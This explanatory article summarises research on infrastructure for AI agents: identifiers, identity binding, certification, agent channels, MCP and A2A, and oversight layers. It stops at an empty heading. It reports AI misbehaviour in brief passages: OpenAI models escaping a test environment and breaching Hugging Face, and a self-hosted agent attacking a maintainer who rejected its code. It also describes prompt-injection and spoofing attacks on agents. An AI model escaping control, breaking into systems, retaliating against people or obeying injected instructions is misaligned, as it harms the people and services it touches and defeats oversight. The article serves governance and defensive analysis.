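# How the 2025 paper "Infrastructure for AI Agents" extends proposals for agent IDs

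## The 2024 proposals for agent identifiers and activity logs

The 2025 paper *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, by Chan, Wei and colleagues, describes the shared technical systems and protocols that AI agents will need around them, in addition to whatever training makes the agents themselves behave well. It groups these systems into those that attribute actions to someone, those that shape how agents deal with others, and those that respond when an agent causes harm.

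"Infrastructure for AI Agents" draws openly, in its part on agent IDs, on two 2024 papers that proposed identifiers and logs for agents. Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford, is the first author of all three papers, and Nitarshan Rajkumar and Markus Anderljung co-authored them.

### Agents, signatures and tokens

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out actions in open-ended settings, such as buying goods online or making phone calls. Unlike a chatbot, which talks only to its user, an agent also deals with counterparties such as booking sites, banks, strangers and other agents. Usually a company, called the deployer, runs the system for many users at once. Each user has a separate agent instance, which is a running copy with its own history, memory and tools. Two instances of the same model can behave very differently, because one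 user may be a fraudster, or one instance may have read a web page in which an attacker hid instructions (prompt injection). A hotel that knows only which company's product is making a booking therefore knows little about the instance it is dealing with.

The 2024 proposals rely heavily on technology that websites already use, including digital signatures. To make a digital signature, a sender runs a message and a secret number, the private key, through a calculation. Anyone who has the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. Signing leaves the message readable, because a signature protects authenticity and integrity but not confidentiality, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *digital signature*.

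A digital signature alone doesn't show whose key made it. IEEE's *Digital signatures* explains that certificate authorities solve this by issuing signed certificates that bind a public key to an identity. For a website, the identity is a domain name, and the certificate is called a TLS certificate, after the protocol that encrypts web traffic. A browser checks the certificate when it opens a secure (HTTPS) connection. This confirms that the visitor has reached the real example.com, but not that the people behind it are honest, a limit that also applies to agents.

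OAuth is a standard that solves a different problem, which is how to give a service limited access to a user's account without sharing the password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) gives the example of a woman who wants a printing service to fetch her pictures from a photo-sharing site. If she shared her password, the printing service would have full access to her account until she changed it. With OAuth, she logs in at a server that the photo site trusts and approves the request there. The server then gives the printing service an access token, a string that represents limited permission for a limited time, and the photo site accepts the token in place of the password. An agent can get access to a user's calendar or hotel account in the same way.

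### Three ways to see what agents do

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) addresses a shortage of information about AI agents. An agent can take many consequential steps before any person notices. It can also create further agents to do parts of its task, and the paper says nobody had a method for detecting this. The paper defines "visibility" as information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used, and assesses three measures for increasing it.

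An agent identifier marks an output as the work of an agent. Its form depends on the output. An image could carry a watermark, for example, and a request to a booking site could carry an extra line in its header. The identifier might show only that some agent was involved, or it might point to a particular one. Developers and deployers could also attach an "agent card" with information about the underlying system, such as test results and past incidents, and about the instance, including its goal, tools and permissions and whether a person or another agent had set it up. The card could also name the user, the developers and the hardware provider. A bank might refuse a request if the card lacked some assurance about security.

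Real-time monitoring uses software to check an agent's activity as it happens and flag or block individual steps. For example, it could delay a large payment until the deployer had verified that the user approved it, much as banks suspend an account when they suspect fraud. Monitoring doesn't require storing the activity, just as a messaging app can filter out an abusive message without keeping a copy of the chat. "Visibility into AI Agents" suggests this difference would matter to business customers worried about confidentiality. However, monitoring only catches problems that can be recognised immediately, such as a breach of a spending cap or the use of a forbidden tool.

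Activity logs record an agent's inputs and outputs so that investigators can examine harm discovered later. Suppose an agent screens job applicants, interviews them and decides whom to hire. A bias in its choices may become apparent only across many decisions and many companies, perhaps after the agent has stopped running. The logs would have to remain available after the agent stops, and investigators might have to combine logs from several agents.

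The deployer holds most of this information. It runs the agent, so every input and output passes through its systems, and it can attach the identifier, monitor the agent and keep the fullest log. It may also choose not to store anything, and some cloud providers were already selling language models to some customers with no logging. A service provider such as an airline sees only the requests it receives and its own replies, though its log may show more clearly what the agent did there. A regulator has none of this information at first. If it received complaints about a financial scam, it would take the identifier from the transactions, match it to an agent card, and ask the deployer to investigate the agent or shut it down.

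Chan and colleagues offered these measures as a range of options, from light to intrusive, and did not call for their immediate adoption. They specified the identifier loosely. An identifier that shows only that an agent acted would satisfy a disclosure rule, but it would be of little use to the regulator in the scam case, who needs to know which agent it was.

### An ID for each instance

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines an ID as a container for an identifier and a set of attributes. The identifier is a unique string that refers to one instance of an AI system. An attribute is any information relevant to that instance, and the ID can either include it or link to it. The paper compares this to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one plane and lets an inspector find its maintenance and incident history.

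The ID proposal assumes a simple string format, `system_identifier:instance_identifier`. All instances of a system share the first half, and each instance has its own second half. For example, two people using the same assistant might have the hypothetical IDs `assistant-v4:81f3` and `assistant-v4:c20a`. If the deployer swaps the underlying model, the first half should change. A customer's fine-tuned version should also get a new first half, with a link back to the original.

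"IDs for AI Systems" treats an instance as roughly one chat session. It tentatively suggests that a reopened session should keep its old ID, since past incidents still bear on how that session will behave. If a user regenerates an answer and continues with both versions, the two branches need separate IDs with links to their common ancestor. Similar links would connect an agent to any instances it creates, which the paper calls its descendants. The paper suggests that deployers start by including these links in an ID, along with a system card (the developer's published description of a system) and a database of incidents. It acknowledges that users could break the links by manually copying the contents of one session into a new one.

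An ID is useful only if the party receiving it can trust it. The paper lists four conditions for this trust and pairs each of the first three with an attack and existing technology that could defend against it.

| Condition | Attack | Existing technology |
|---|---|---|
| The ID received is the same as the ID its author created | Tampering: someone alters the ID in transit | TLS encryption |
| The claimed author really is the author | ID spoofing: someone makes up an ID and passes it off as the author's | The author's digital signature, perhaps with a trusted third party vouching for the key |
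| The ID belongs to the instance in question | Instance spoofing: someone attaches a genuine ID to another instance | Content-provenance standards such as C2PA |
| The recipient trusts the author | None given | None given |

In instance spoofing, the least familiar of these attacks, a fraudster could copy a respectable agent's signed ID and present it as the ID of his own agent. The signature would still be valid because the ID is real. C2PA, a standard for attaching verifiable claims about origin to content, would tie the ID to the particular outputs of the instance that owns it. Later schemes in which agents sign their web requests address much the same problem.

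The paper leaves the last condition out of scope, along with the question of whether the attributes are accurate. This is a large omission, because even a perfectly verifiable ID can carry stale or false information. For example, as of April 2024 OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the model's system card.

### The scam-call example

The most detailed example of how IDs could be used in the 2024 proposals concerns telephone fraud. A user tells an agent to make scam calls. The agent creates several sub-agents, possibly at different deployers, and has them place the calls through a telephone company. The company records each call with the sub-agent's ID, which names the sub-agent's deployer and links to the original agent's ID. When victims complain, the company goes to the police, who check the call records and contact the deployers, with a warrant for the logs if necessary.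 The police can then follow the links from the sub-agents to the original agent, and from there to the user.

Without IDs the police could try IP addresses, the numbers that devices use to reach one another on the internet. If the telephone company had recorded them, internet providers could trace the sub-agents. An IP address may change, however, and several people may share one, so it does not reliably pick out an agent instance. API tokens, the strings that programs present when they call a service, have a different shortcoming. They tell one service which user or device is calling, and do not identify the caller at another service. A company can revoke the token of a misbehaving agent and the agent can simply go elsewhere. OAuth tokens do not show which agent created which sub-agent either, as Chan and colleagues point out in the 2025 paper. (They also call such tokens service-specific,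 which is a little strong: Hardt allows one server to issue tokens that several services accept.)

The ID adds a way to trace activity across services and from child to parent. Chan and colleagues concede that in this case IDs might only "save time during incident investigation", and might not make possible anything that was impossible before.

The example also depends on a link between an agent at one deployer and a sub-agent at another, but the paper explains how to create links only within a single deployer's systems, in cases such as reopened sessions and regenerated answers. For links between companies, it advises only that a company building on another company's model should pass on the ID it receives. A fraudster would have good reason to choose deployers that don't do this, or to use none at all. The paper's answer to this problem is that the telephone service could refuse to connect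 any agent without an ID. That would move the burden from the deployers to the telephone company, which would have to tell agents from ordinary software and from people.

### Why only limited experiments

Because the benefit is uncertain, the authors recommend limited experiments rather than a universal requirement. They would start where an AI system can have the greatest effect on the world, in large financial transactions and in services for contacting people, such as telephone lines, messaging and crowdwork platforms. A bank could process requests without an ID more slowly. Governments could go further and require financial institutions to ask for IDs when an AI system moves a large sum.

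The 2024 proposals are cautious partly because of cost and privacy, and partly because of the risk of relying on IDs too much. If spoofing were easy, someone could send spam under another person's ID, and the innocent user might lack the money or expertise to show that the system had failed. The proposals therefore advise against using IDs as the only evidence in an investigation. Another concern is that agents with IDs could come to deal mainly with one another, which would put everyone else at a severe disadvantage and might leave users no real choice about joining. These are good reasons for a trial, but a small voluntary one will provide little evidence about determined fraudsters, who would not take part.

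### Agents that users run themselves

Nearly all the proposals described so far depend on a deployer. That was reasonable in 2024, and Chan and colleagues defended it in the visibility paper, arguing that the most capable models were available only through deployers. They also considered people who run agents on their own or rented hardware. Companies that rent out computing power might notice very large deployments, and service providers might require identifiers before giving an agent access. In the ID paper, Chan and colleagues say they have not worked out how IDs would function without a deployer.

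The gap has since become much more important. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes OpenClaw, an assistant that users host themselves and that can create sub-agents. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that more than 360,000 people had starred it on GitHub by May 2026, five months after its code first appeared there. Users often still pay a deployer for the underlying model, but the memory, tools and outgoing requests are on the user's side, where the deployer cannot attach an ID. Such agents have already caused harm. *No One to Blame* (2026) examines a case in which an OpenClaw agent attacked the maintainer of an open-source project after the agent's proposed code change was rejected.

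If services began to insist on IDs, people running their own agents would have to go through a deployer or be shut out, unless they could easily get an ID themselves. Both 2024 papers suggest the same possible solution, an automated issuer modelled on Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority that gives websites free certificates. The issuer would work with the software people use to run agents, so that a user could easily request an ID and attach it to an agent.

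For websites, the process needs no human. Let's Encrypt's *How It Works* explains that software on the web server requests a certificate and receives a challenge, such as putting a file at a particular address on the site. The certificate authority checks from several points on the network that the file is there, then issues the certificate. The same software can later renew the certificate or ask the authority to revoke it. *10 years* (2025), an anniversary account by Internet Security Research Group, the non-profit behind Let's Encrypt, reports that the service often issues ten million certificates a day, and that the share of web connections using HTTPS rose from below 30% to around 80% in about five years.

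The hard part of copying website certificates for agents is deciding what the issuer should check. An issuer can automatically test whether someone controls a website's domain name, but an agent on someone's laptop has no obvious equivalent. Chan and colleagues leave the practical details to later work, some of which has begun in draft form. *X.509 Certificate Profile for Autonomous AI Agent Identity* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a certificate format for agents, but it is an individual submission with no formal standing at the body that sets internet standards. The open specification behind Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* ties each agent to a domain name, which gives the issuer something to test but means that anyone running an agent at home would need a domain first.

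## The case for shared infrastructure, and how actions would be attributed

The 2024 proposals dealt with the information that should accompany an agent. "Infrastructure for AI Agents" starts from a more general problem. Most work on AI safety tries to change the agent itself, for example by training it to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and resist hidden commands on web pages. Chan and colleagues call these measures system-level interventions, and argue that they do little for the people and companies that have to deal with an agent from outside.

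Even good training doesn't assure a stranger that someone will be held responsible for what an agent does. A small hotel that receives a booking from an unfamiliar agent can't inspect the agent's training, and good training might only make the agent follow the instructions of a user who is paying with a stolen card. Even if developers could train an agent to refuse every illegal instruction, the hotel couldn't tell that agent from one whose user had removed the safeguards. If something went wrong, the hotel would need a person or company to pay for the damage, because the agent isn't a legal entity that anyone could sue or fine.

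A case from July 2026 shows the problem on a larger scale. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems, but did not know whose it was. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models had escaped from a test environment and were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. An ID scheme would probably not have helped Hugging Face, since an intruder using stolen credentials has no reason to present an ID.

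"Infrastructure for AI Agents" compares changing agents themselves with building shared infrastructure by using road safety as an analogy. Driver training changes the driver, whereas traffic lights, roundabouts, emergency lanes and speed cameras change the conditions in which everyone drives. Roads need both, and Chan and colleagues think agents do too. The analogy somewhat favors infrastructure, because governments control the roads and can punish people who ignore traffic lights, while no single body can force every agent on the internet to carry an ID. The paper suggests a partial substitute for legal force. Browsers already warn users about websites without HTTPS, and businesses or other agents could similarly refuse to deal with agents that lack certain safeguards, which would limit the damage those agents could do if enough others refused.

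### What counts as agent infrastructure

Chan and colleagues define agent infrastructure as technical systems and shared protocols outside agents that shape how agents interact with their surroundings and what effects they have. These surroundings include people, websites, other agents, and legal and economic institutions. The infrastructure may be new or extend an existing system, such as a login protocol.

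The definition excludes training and prompting, which act on the agent itself, and the memory systems and rented computing power that an agent needs to run. It also excludes laws and regulators, although "Infrastructure for AI Agents" predicts that infrastructure will make laws easier to apply to agents.

| Function | Component | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Identity binding | Link an agent or its actions to a legal person |
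| Attribution | Certification | Make, check and revoke claims about an agent |
| Attribution | Agent IDs | Identify an agent instance and hold information about it |
| Interaction | Agent channels | Separate agents' traffic from other traffic at a digital service |
| Interaction | Oversight layers | Let a user or someone else step in when an agent acts |
| Interaction | Inter-agent communication | Let agents address and message one another |
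| Interaction | Commitment devices | Enforce agreements between agents |
| Response | Incident reporting | Collect and act on reports of harmful events |
| Response | Rollbacks | Void or undo an agent's actions |

"Infrastructure for AI Agents" is a conceptual catalogue of components and reports no experiments. It describes its list as probably incomplete. For each component, it discusses possible uses, existing alternatives, reasons for adoption, weaknesses and open questions. Much of its case rests on analogies with older systems, such as vehicle registration and website certificates, so the strength of that case depends on how well each analogy fits agents.

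### Linking an agent to someone who can answer for it

Identity binding means authenticating the identity of a legal person, which can be a human or an organisation such as a company, and then linking that identity to an agent or its actions. Car registration works the same way. A registry records who is responsible for each car, and the licence plate links the car on the road to that record, so a speed camera's photo can be traced to whoever is responsible.

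Banks already carry out the first step under know-your-customer rules, which require them to verify their customers' identities. If an agent makes a payment from a customer's account, the bank can attribute the payment to that customer without new technology. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that some services know their users only by a pseudonym, and that no comparable system exists for agents that deal directly with each other. There is also no standard way to identify other parties who might share responsibility, such as a manager who reviews the agent's work or an insurer that covers its mistakes.

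The second step, linking actions to an agent, is harder. A deployer could put identity information in the metadata of an agent's output, or in a watermark, but people can strip metadata and may be able to remove watermarks. It's also unclear how detailed the link should be. "Infrastructure for AI Agents" describes tying individual mouse clicks to an agent as probably infeasible, and leaves open whether it would be better to link groups of actions.

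Binding would make it harder for one person to pose as many. "Infrastructure for AI Agents" cites the case of someone who fraudulently obtained more than $10 million in royalties from Spotify by generating music automatically and streaming it from fake accounts. If Spotify had required a different verified person behind each account, the fraud would have been much harder. But binding wouldn't settle who is liable for harm. If an attacker hijacks an agent, the injured party may learn the name of the agent's user, but a court might still have to divide the blame among the user, the deployer and the attacker.

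The main objection to identity binding is the loss of anonymity. People who fear exposure may be less willing to report wrongdoing or express new ideas, and publishing someone's identity can put them in physical danger. Chan and colleagues accept that binding may not be appropriate for every use of agents, but reply that an identity can be linked to an agent without being made public. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and reveal it only when necessary, much as internet providers can share information about their customers in a criminal investigation. Those dealing with the agent might learn only that a real person is responsible for it.

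Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a more specific version of this idea, which came out of a workshop in August 2026. (Gillian Hadfield is also a senior author of the 2025 paper.) An agent would register with a third party, which would link the agent to a legal person and issue a pseudonymous identifier. A counterparty could ignore the identifier, confirm that it exists, or ask the registry for details such as the limits of the agent's authority. A neutral third party could hold the most sensitive data and disclose it only through a legal process after the agent caused harm. Hadfield and colleagues say existing and proposed standards could support such a scheme, but that the infrastructure to identify and track today's agents is still lacking.

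"Infrastructure for AI Agents" calls these identifiers "pairwise", which in login standards means that each counterparty sees a different one. If the term means the same here, two shops couldn't compare their records to build a profile of a customer. They also couldn't discover that the same agent had cheated them both, unless the registry helped.

An intermediary protects users well against curious shops, but less well against hackers and governments, since its records would be valuable to steal and officials could demand them. In the 2024 ID paper, Chan and colleagues warned that overreaching governments might force deployers to reveal their users. Moving the names to a registry wouldn't remove this risk. The 2025 paper leaves open who should be able to request a name from an intermediary, and under what conditions, though the answer would matter a great deal to a whistleblower.

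### Certifying how an agent behaves

A counterparty that knows someone is responsible for an agent may also want to know about the agent's capabilities and behaviour. Certification infrastructure would let people make claims about an agent, verify them, and revoke any that stop being true. A certificate might cover which tools the agent can use, how much autonomy its user has authorised, or whether it deletes confidential information after a negotiation. The claims could come from the user, the deployer or an outside auditor. If counterparties preferred agents with good certificates, developers would have a reason to build agents that could earn them.

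Chan and colleagues compare agent certificates to website certificates, but a website certificate need only show that its holder controls a domain. Aas (2015), the head of the non-profit behind Let's Encrypt, argued in *The CA's Role in Fighting Phishing and Malware* that certificate authorities were poorly placed to judge a site's conduct. They see too little of a site's content, which can change faster than they can issue and revoke certificates. A fraudster turned away by one authority can also try another. Let's Encrypt at first checked domains against Google's list of dangerous sites, but it stopped in January 2019.

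Many people have nonetheless taken a secure connection as a sign that a site is honest. Google found in 2021 that only 11% of Chrome users correctly understood the browser's lock icon, according to Bitdefender. Bitdefender also says that most phishing sites use HTTPS. Agent certificates could easily cause the same confusion, and they would have to cover what Aas thought certificate authorities couldn't judge.

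In an example from the 2024 ID paper, a user is about to send sensitive information to another person's agent and wants to know that nobody has hijacked it with a prompt injection. A trusted third party reads the agent's interaction history, finds no injection and adds a certificate to the agent's ID. But the third party would see everything the agent had done, and the certificate might be out of date as soon as the agent read another web page. Chan and colleagues suggest that an auditor could instead test the agent's behaviour at the time of the interaction, which would avoid exposing the history but might miss a well-hidden injection.

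Other claims may be impossible to verify. The 2025 paper gives the example of a useful limit on how likely an agent is to ever violate a safety constraint, and recommends that certificates include only what people can feasibly know. In some cases the counterparty can check the work instead of the agent, as when someone who hires a programming agent tests the code it writes.

### The TRUSTe precedent

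Even when a claim is easy to check, a certifier may not check it properly. Chan and colleagues illustrate this with TRUSTe, a company that sold privacy seals for websites to display. They cite Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (2009), which tested whether websites with the seal were more trustworthy than those without it.

Edelman examined about half a million of the most popular websites, using traffic data from a large American internet provider, and matched them against TRUSTe's membership list. He judged their conduct with data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software gave each sign-up form a different email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed downloads on virtual computers to look for spyware. Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with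 13,148 (2.5%) of the 528,457 sites without one.

A seal should increase a visitor's trust only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. But Edelman found the seal on about 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy sites, compared with about 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy ones. The pattern persisted when he controlled for traffic and type of domain, and when he looked only at sites with forms or downloads, which have more ways of failing the tests.

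Edelman attributes this to adverse selection. The seal was easy to get, so it attracted sites that needed to look more trustworthy than they were. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments and collected fees from the sites it certified. Edelman cites a company fact sheet that recorded only two revoked certificates in ten years.

The study has some weaknesses. SiteAdvisor's tests did not measure compliance with TRUSTe's rules, which a site could satisfy while sending its users hundreds of emails a week. Edelman also disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. TRUSTe (2006) disputed his conclusion in an earlier version, replying that about 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. This suggests that TRUSTe did some screening, but it doesn't show that sites with the seal were safer than those without it.

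Regulators later faulted the screening as well. The FTC announced a final order against TRUSTe over allegations that it had failed to carry out more than 1,000 promised annual reviews between 2006 and 2013 (FTC, 2015). The company had agreed to pay $200,000 without admitting wrongdoing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). The allegation about reviews concerned the renewal of existing seals, but Chan and colleagues go further, saying that TRUSTe often made no checks at all.

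Stricter certification may work better, but it is hard to scale. BBBOnLine, a competing seal, evaluated its applicants in detail, and only 3 of the 287 certified sites in Edelman's sample were untrustworthy. With so few certified sites, the difference from uncertified sites was not statistically significant. The programme also had a backlog and eventually closed to new applicants. Scale would be a much greater problem for agents, since software can create them in seconds and each instance may need its own certificate.

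To keep certifiers honest, Chan and colleagues suggest oversight and openness about methods. Edelman proposed making certifiers liable for negligent certification. Liability would address the incentive problem more directly, because a certifier that loses money on bad certificates has a reason to turn away paying customers.

### The agent ID as a container

The 2025 paper keeps the agent ID as a container for an identifier and other information, so a counterparty could find the agent's certificates and bound identity in one place.

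In the 2024 ID paper, the ID was the whole proposal, and safety certifications and the user's identity were among the attributes that someone might attach to it. The agent card that Chan and colleagues proposed in "Visibility into AI Agents" also had room for the user's identity and safety test results. By 2025 the ID was one of nine components, and identity binding and certification had become separate systems. The 2025 paper doesn't describe the change this way, and says only that it takes "a broader view" of what agent infrastructure can do.

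Separating the parts lets certification address a question the 2024 ID paper set aside, which is whether the information in an ID is accurate. It also lets people use one part without the others. For example, a bank can link an agent's payments to a customer even if the agent has no ID.

### An order for paper cups

An invented example shows what each technology would add. Maya runs a café and asks her agent to reorder paper cups. The agent creates a sub-agent, which places the order with an online shop.

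The sub-agent first opens a TLS connection, which confirms it has reached the right domain. On ordinary shopping sites only the website presents a certificate, so the shop learns almost nothing about its customer except an IP address.

If Maya has an account at the shop and has approved access to it, the sub-agent can also present an OAuth token. The shop then knows that the request has permission to use her account, and what that permission covers. But the shop may know Maya only by an email address. The token also doesn't link the sub-agent to the agent that created it, or to any trouble at other shops.

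The shop would learn more from an agent ID with a bound identity and a certificate. The identifier would show which instance was ordering and link it to the agent that created it. The bound identity would show that an intermediary had verified a legal person behind the order, even if the shop never learned Maya's name. The certificate might contain an auditor's claim that the agent asks its user to approve any purchase above €500. If the sub-agent ordered 40,000 cups instead of 4,000 and Maya refused to pay, the shop could ask the intermediary to identify her or pass the shop's claim on to her.

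The shop still wouldn't know how many cups Maya wanted. It would also have to work out whether the certificate applied to the sub-agent or only to the agent that created it, and the two might run on different models. Chan and colleagues list a closely related open question: how a counterparty can verify that a certificate belongs to the instance it is dealing with. For a small order, the shop might reasonably ignore these problems and ask for payment in advance. The extra information would matter more for large orders on credit.

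An ID could also help people who want to harm Maya. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could steal or compromise IDs, and that IDs that depend on certificate authorities would share those authorities' security problems. If a thief spoofed the ID of Maya's agent, her verified identity would make the false evidence against her more convincing.

An attacker could misuse an ID without stealing it. If shops recorded activity by agent ID and the records leaked, he could find an agent that made large payments and see which websites it often used. He could then plant a prompt injection on one of those sites to try to make the agent send him money. In the 2024 ID paper, Chan and colleagues similarly worried that advertisers and political groups might track an agent's ID across services, as they track people with cookies, and then try to influence its user through the agent.

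The 2025 paper leaves as research questions how to limit these abuses, when an ID should link to information about the user, and whether having an agent's identifier should entitle someone to contact it. Frequently changing an agent's identifier would make the agent harder to follow, but would also make past incidents harder to trace unless a registry recorded the changes.

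## How agents would interact, and how harm would be reported and undone

A service that knows who is responsible for an agent still has to decide how to give the agent access. "Infrastructure for AI Agents" proposes agent channels, which separate agents' traffic from people's traffic at existing services such as payment companies and booking sites. Agent channels differ from inter-agent communication, which lets agents find and message one another. For example, an agent uses an agent channel when it books a room through a hotel's special interface for software, and inter-agent communication when it negotiates the price with the hotel's own agent.

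### A separate entrance for agents

Organisations already separate digital traffic for safety. Payment companies isolate the systems that handle card data, and a home router can put visitors on a guest network with fewer privileges. Chan and colleagues describe two ways to separate agents' traffic. A service could offer agents a separate software interface for structured requests, so they don't have to click through web pages. Alternatively, the network could separate their traffic by giving agents their own block of IP addresses or using separate routing systems.

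Separating agents' traffic from people's would be most useful in an emergency. If a malicious message spread like a computer worm, with each hijacked agent passing it on, a service could close its agent channel while people kept using the website. At other times, the service could use the channel to measure agent activity, require IDs, or apply special rules, such as a right to reverse purchases. Attackers would have fewer places to hide instructions in the channel than on a web page, although they could still put them in text.

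An agent can still ignore the channel and use the website. Chan and colleagues suggest making the channel more attractive, for example by allowing more requests per minute. The service could also try to catch agents on its human pages, but CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep software out) are unreliable, and agents can write ordinary programs that contact the service for them. Ordinary software using the agent channel is less of a problem, because the service can apply the same rules to it.

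The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a working example of a separate interface. A service runs an MCP server that offers a list of tools, such as a search function. The agent's software picks a tool and sends the server an HTTP request with the necessary details. Since the July 2026 version, the request's header has to include the tool's name, so a gateway can limit or redirect traffic without reading the rest of the request (Model Context Protocol, 2026). In the announcement of that version, the software company Honeycomb said that agents now make nearly 20% of its monthly interactive queries. A company can measure this share much more easily when agents and people use separate interfaces.

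MCP does only part of what Chan and colleagues want from a channel. It gives agents a separate way to reach a service, but the service can still leave its website open to them. The sample request in the announcement gives the name and version of the client software, which is much less information than an agent ID would provide.

### Whether agents still need the channel

In 2025, Chan and colleagues called agent channels time-sensitive. Agents at the time had difficulty with interfaces designed for people, so an easier route would have attracted them. Once agents could use ordinary websites well, services would have less to offer them for using a separate channel.

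Agents have since improved a lot. OSWorld tests agents on office tasks, such as editing spreadsheets and sending email, on a real computer. The best success rate rose from about 12% in 2024 to 72.6% in late 2025 and 90.2% in August 2026, according to the Hangzhou newspaper report *杭州AI团队登顶全球权威测试榜单* (沈, 2026). Humans score 72.4%, according to gentic.news. Claude Fable 5 reached 86.0% through the graphical interface alone, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), so special access to the computer does not explain the gains.

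Longer tasks are still difficult. Steel.dev lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% on the harder OSWorld 2.0 with partial credit, but only 41.7% under strict scoring. Anthropic had modified some tasks and the grading for that run. Agents can also be slow. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on the same test and took about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Dong (2026) found in *OSWorld-Pro* that even leading models still made mistakes when clicking.

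The change that Chan and colleagues expected has therefore largely happened. Services can no longer count on agents needing a separate channel, but they can still attract agents to one by making it fast and reliable. OSWorld doesn't test websites that try to keep bots out, where agents may have a stronger reason to use the official channel.

### How agents reach one another

To communicate with each other, agents need an addressing system, a messaging protocol and rules for using them. Existing services for people often don't suit agents. For example, opening a Gmail account requires a phone number. But agents can use HTTP, the web's basic protocol, and Google built its Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) on it.

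In A2A, an agent publishes an "agent card" at a standard web address, describing its skills and how to reach it. Another agent reads the card and sends a message, which usually starts a task with its own number. The second agent can follow the task's progress, answer questions or ask to cancel it. The 2024 proposals used "agent card" for something different, a record of the agent's background.

Google launched A2A in April 2025 and later gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. The first stable version appeared in March 2026, and that August A2A joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation runs. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) describes how Huawei's phone assistant, Celia, can use A2A to hand a long-running task to an agent inside another company's app. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A*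 (2026) presents A2A and MCP as complementary, since MCP connects agents to tools and databases while A2A connects them to each other.

A2A handles basic addressing and messaging, but leaves out much of what Chan and colleagues hoped to combine with them. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, points out that A2A has no standard registry for finding agents and that payment goes through a separate protocol. The operations he lists connect one client with one agent, whereas Chan and colleagues wanted the option of broadcasting, for example to warn many agents about a security flaw.

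Identity is the most important omission. The Agentic AI Foundation says signed cards allow "cryptographic identity verification". Ghumare gives a narrower and more accurate description, in which the reader must still decide whether to trust the organisation that holds the key, even when the signature is valid. Attackers can copy a trusted agent's card and change only the address, or hide instructions in the description for the next agent to read. Chan and colleagues had warned that an addressing system would help scammers find targets and that worms could spread through agents' messages.

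| Function | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Separate route into a service | Yes, if agents choose to use it | Only where the service has its own agent |
| Messages between agents | Not its main purpose | Yes |
| Evidence of who is responsible | Client software and its version | Signed card, which shows only whose key signed it |
| A chance for someone to step in | Confirmation during a tool call | Pause until someone authorises the next step |
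| Help with unwanted actions | Warning label on destructive tools | Request to cancel a task |

### Letting someone step in

An oversight layer combines a monitor that detects when an agent needs outside intervention with an interface that lets someone intervene. That person might reject a payment, or explain the task again to an agent stuck in a loop. The overseer could be the user, a manager at the user's company or a trusted automated system. The layer could also record that a user approved an action, which would help settle who was responsible if the action harmed someone.

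Real-time monitoring, one of the three measures in the 2024 paper "Visibility into AI Agents", reappears in the 2025 paper as part of oversight layers, with more attention to who intervenes and how. Activity logs have no entry of their own in the 2025 list and appear mainly as material for other components. An auditor might need them to certify an agent, and investigators would need similar records after an incident. The 2025 paper doesn't explain this change, and no component on its list ensures that someone keeps the records.

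Companies have a good reason to build oversight layers, because people are more willing to use an agent they can stop. But Chan and colleagues doubt that the market will provide enough of them. They point out that major social media companies have not let users turn down sensational content, because such content increases engagement and advertising revenue. An AI company that earned money from purchases or advertisements could similarly hesitate to let users restrict either. Even if companies offered many controls, they might not help much, because people ignore frequent warnings and tend to trust automated systems too much.

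Experience with MCP partly supports these doubts. Its specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026) recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. A server can label a tool "destructive" so that the user's software asks for confirmation before running it, but a server can also falsely label a tool that deletes files as read-only. A March post about these labels (Model Context Protocol, 2026) reports that developers of autonomous agents see confirmations as friction and prefer to confine the agent to a restricted environment, while business customers want more detailed labels. The market seems to supply oversight to customers who ask for it, which does little to protect third parties whom an agent might harm.

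A2A lets an agent pause a task until someone authorises the next step, and a chain of agents can pass the request up to a person. But AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) points out that the protocol doesn't define what the permission covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. AGNTCY has an interest in emphasising this gap because it offers an identity system meant to fill it, but Ghumare also warns developers not to assume that one approval covers later messages.

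### Making promises enforceable

Two agents may fail to reach an agreement that would benefit both, because neither can be sure the other will keep its word. Commitment devices address this by enforcing the agreement. In escrow, for example, a third party holds the buyer's money until the goods arrive. In an assurance contract, the model behind Kickstarter, people pay for a project only if enough others do. Chan and colleagues imagine agents using such devices to fund shared projects, or to promise to avoid a risky activity as long as others do too.

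Chan and colleagues expect software to be the more fruitful approach in the short term, especially smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that transfer money when certain conditions hold. Agents can already use these much as people do, but a program can't easily check facts about the physical world, such as whether a builder has finished a roof. Commitments can also cause harm when they work as intended. An agent that misunderstands its user could irrevocably commit money to the wrong project, and a group of agents might cooperate in ways that harm everyone else.

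### Agents as witnesses

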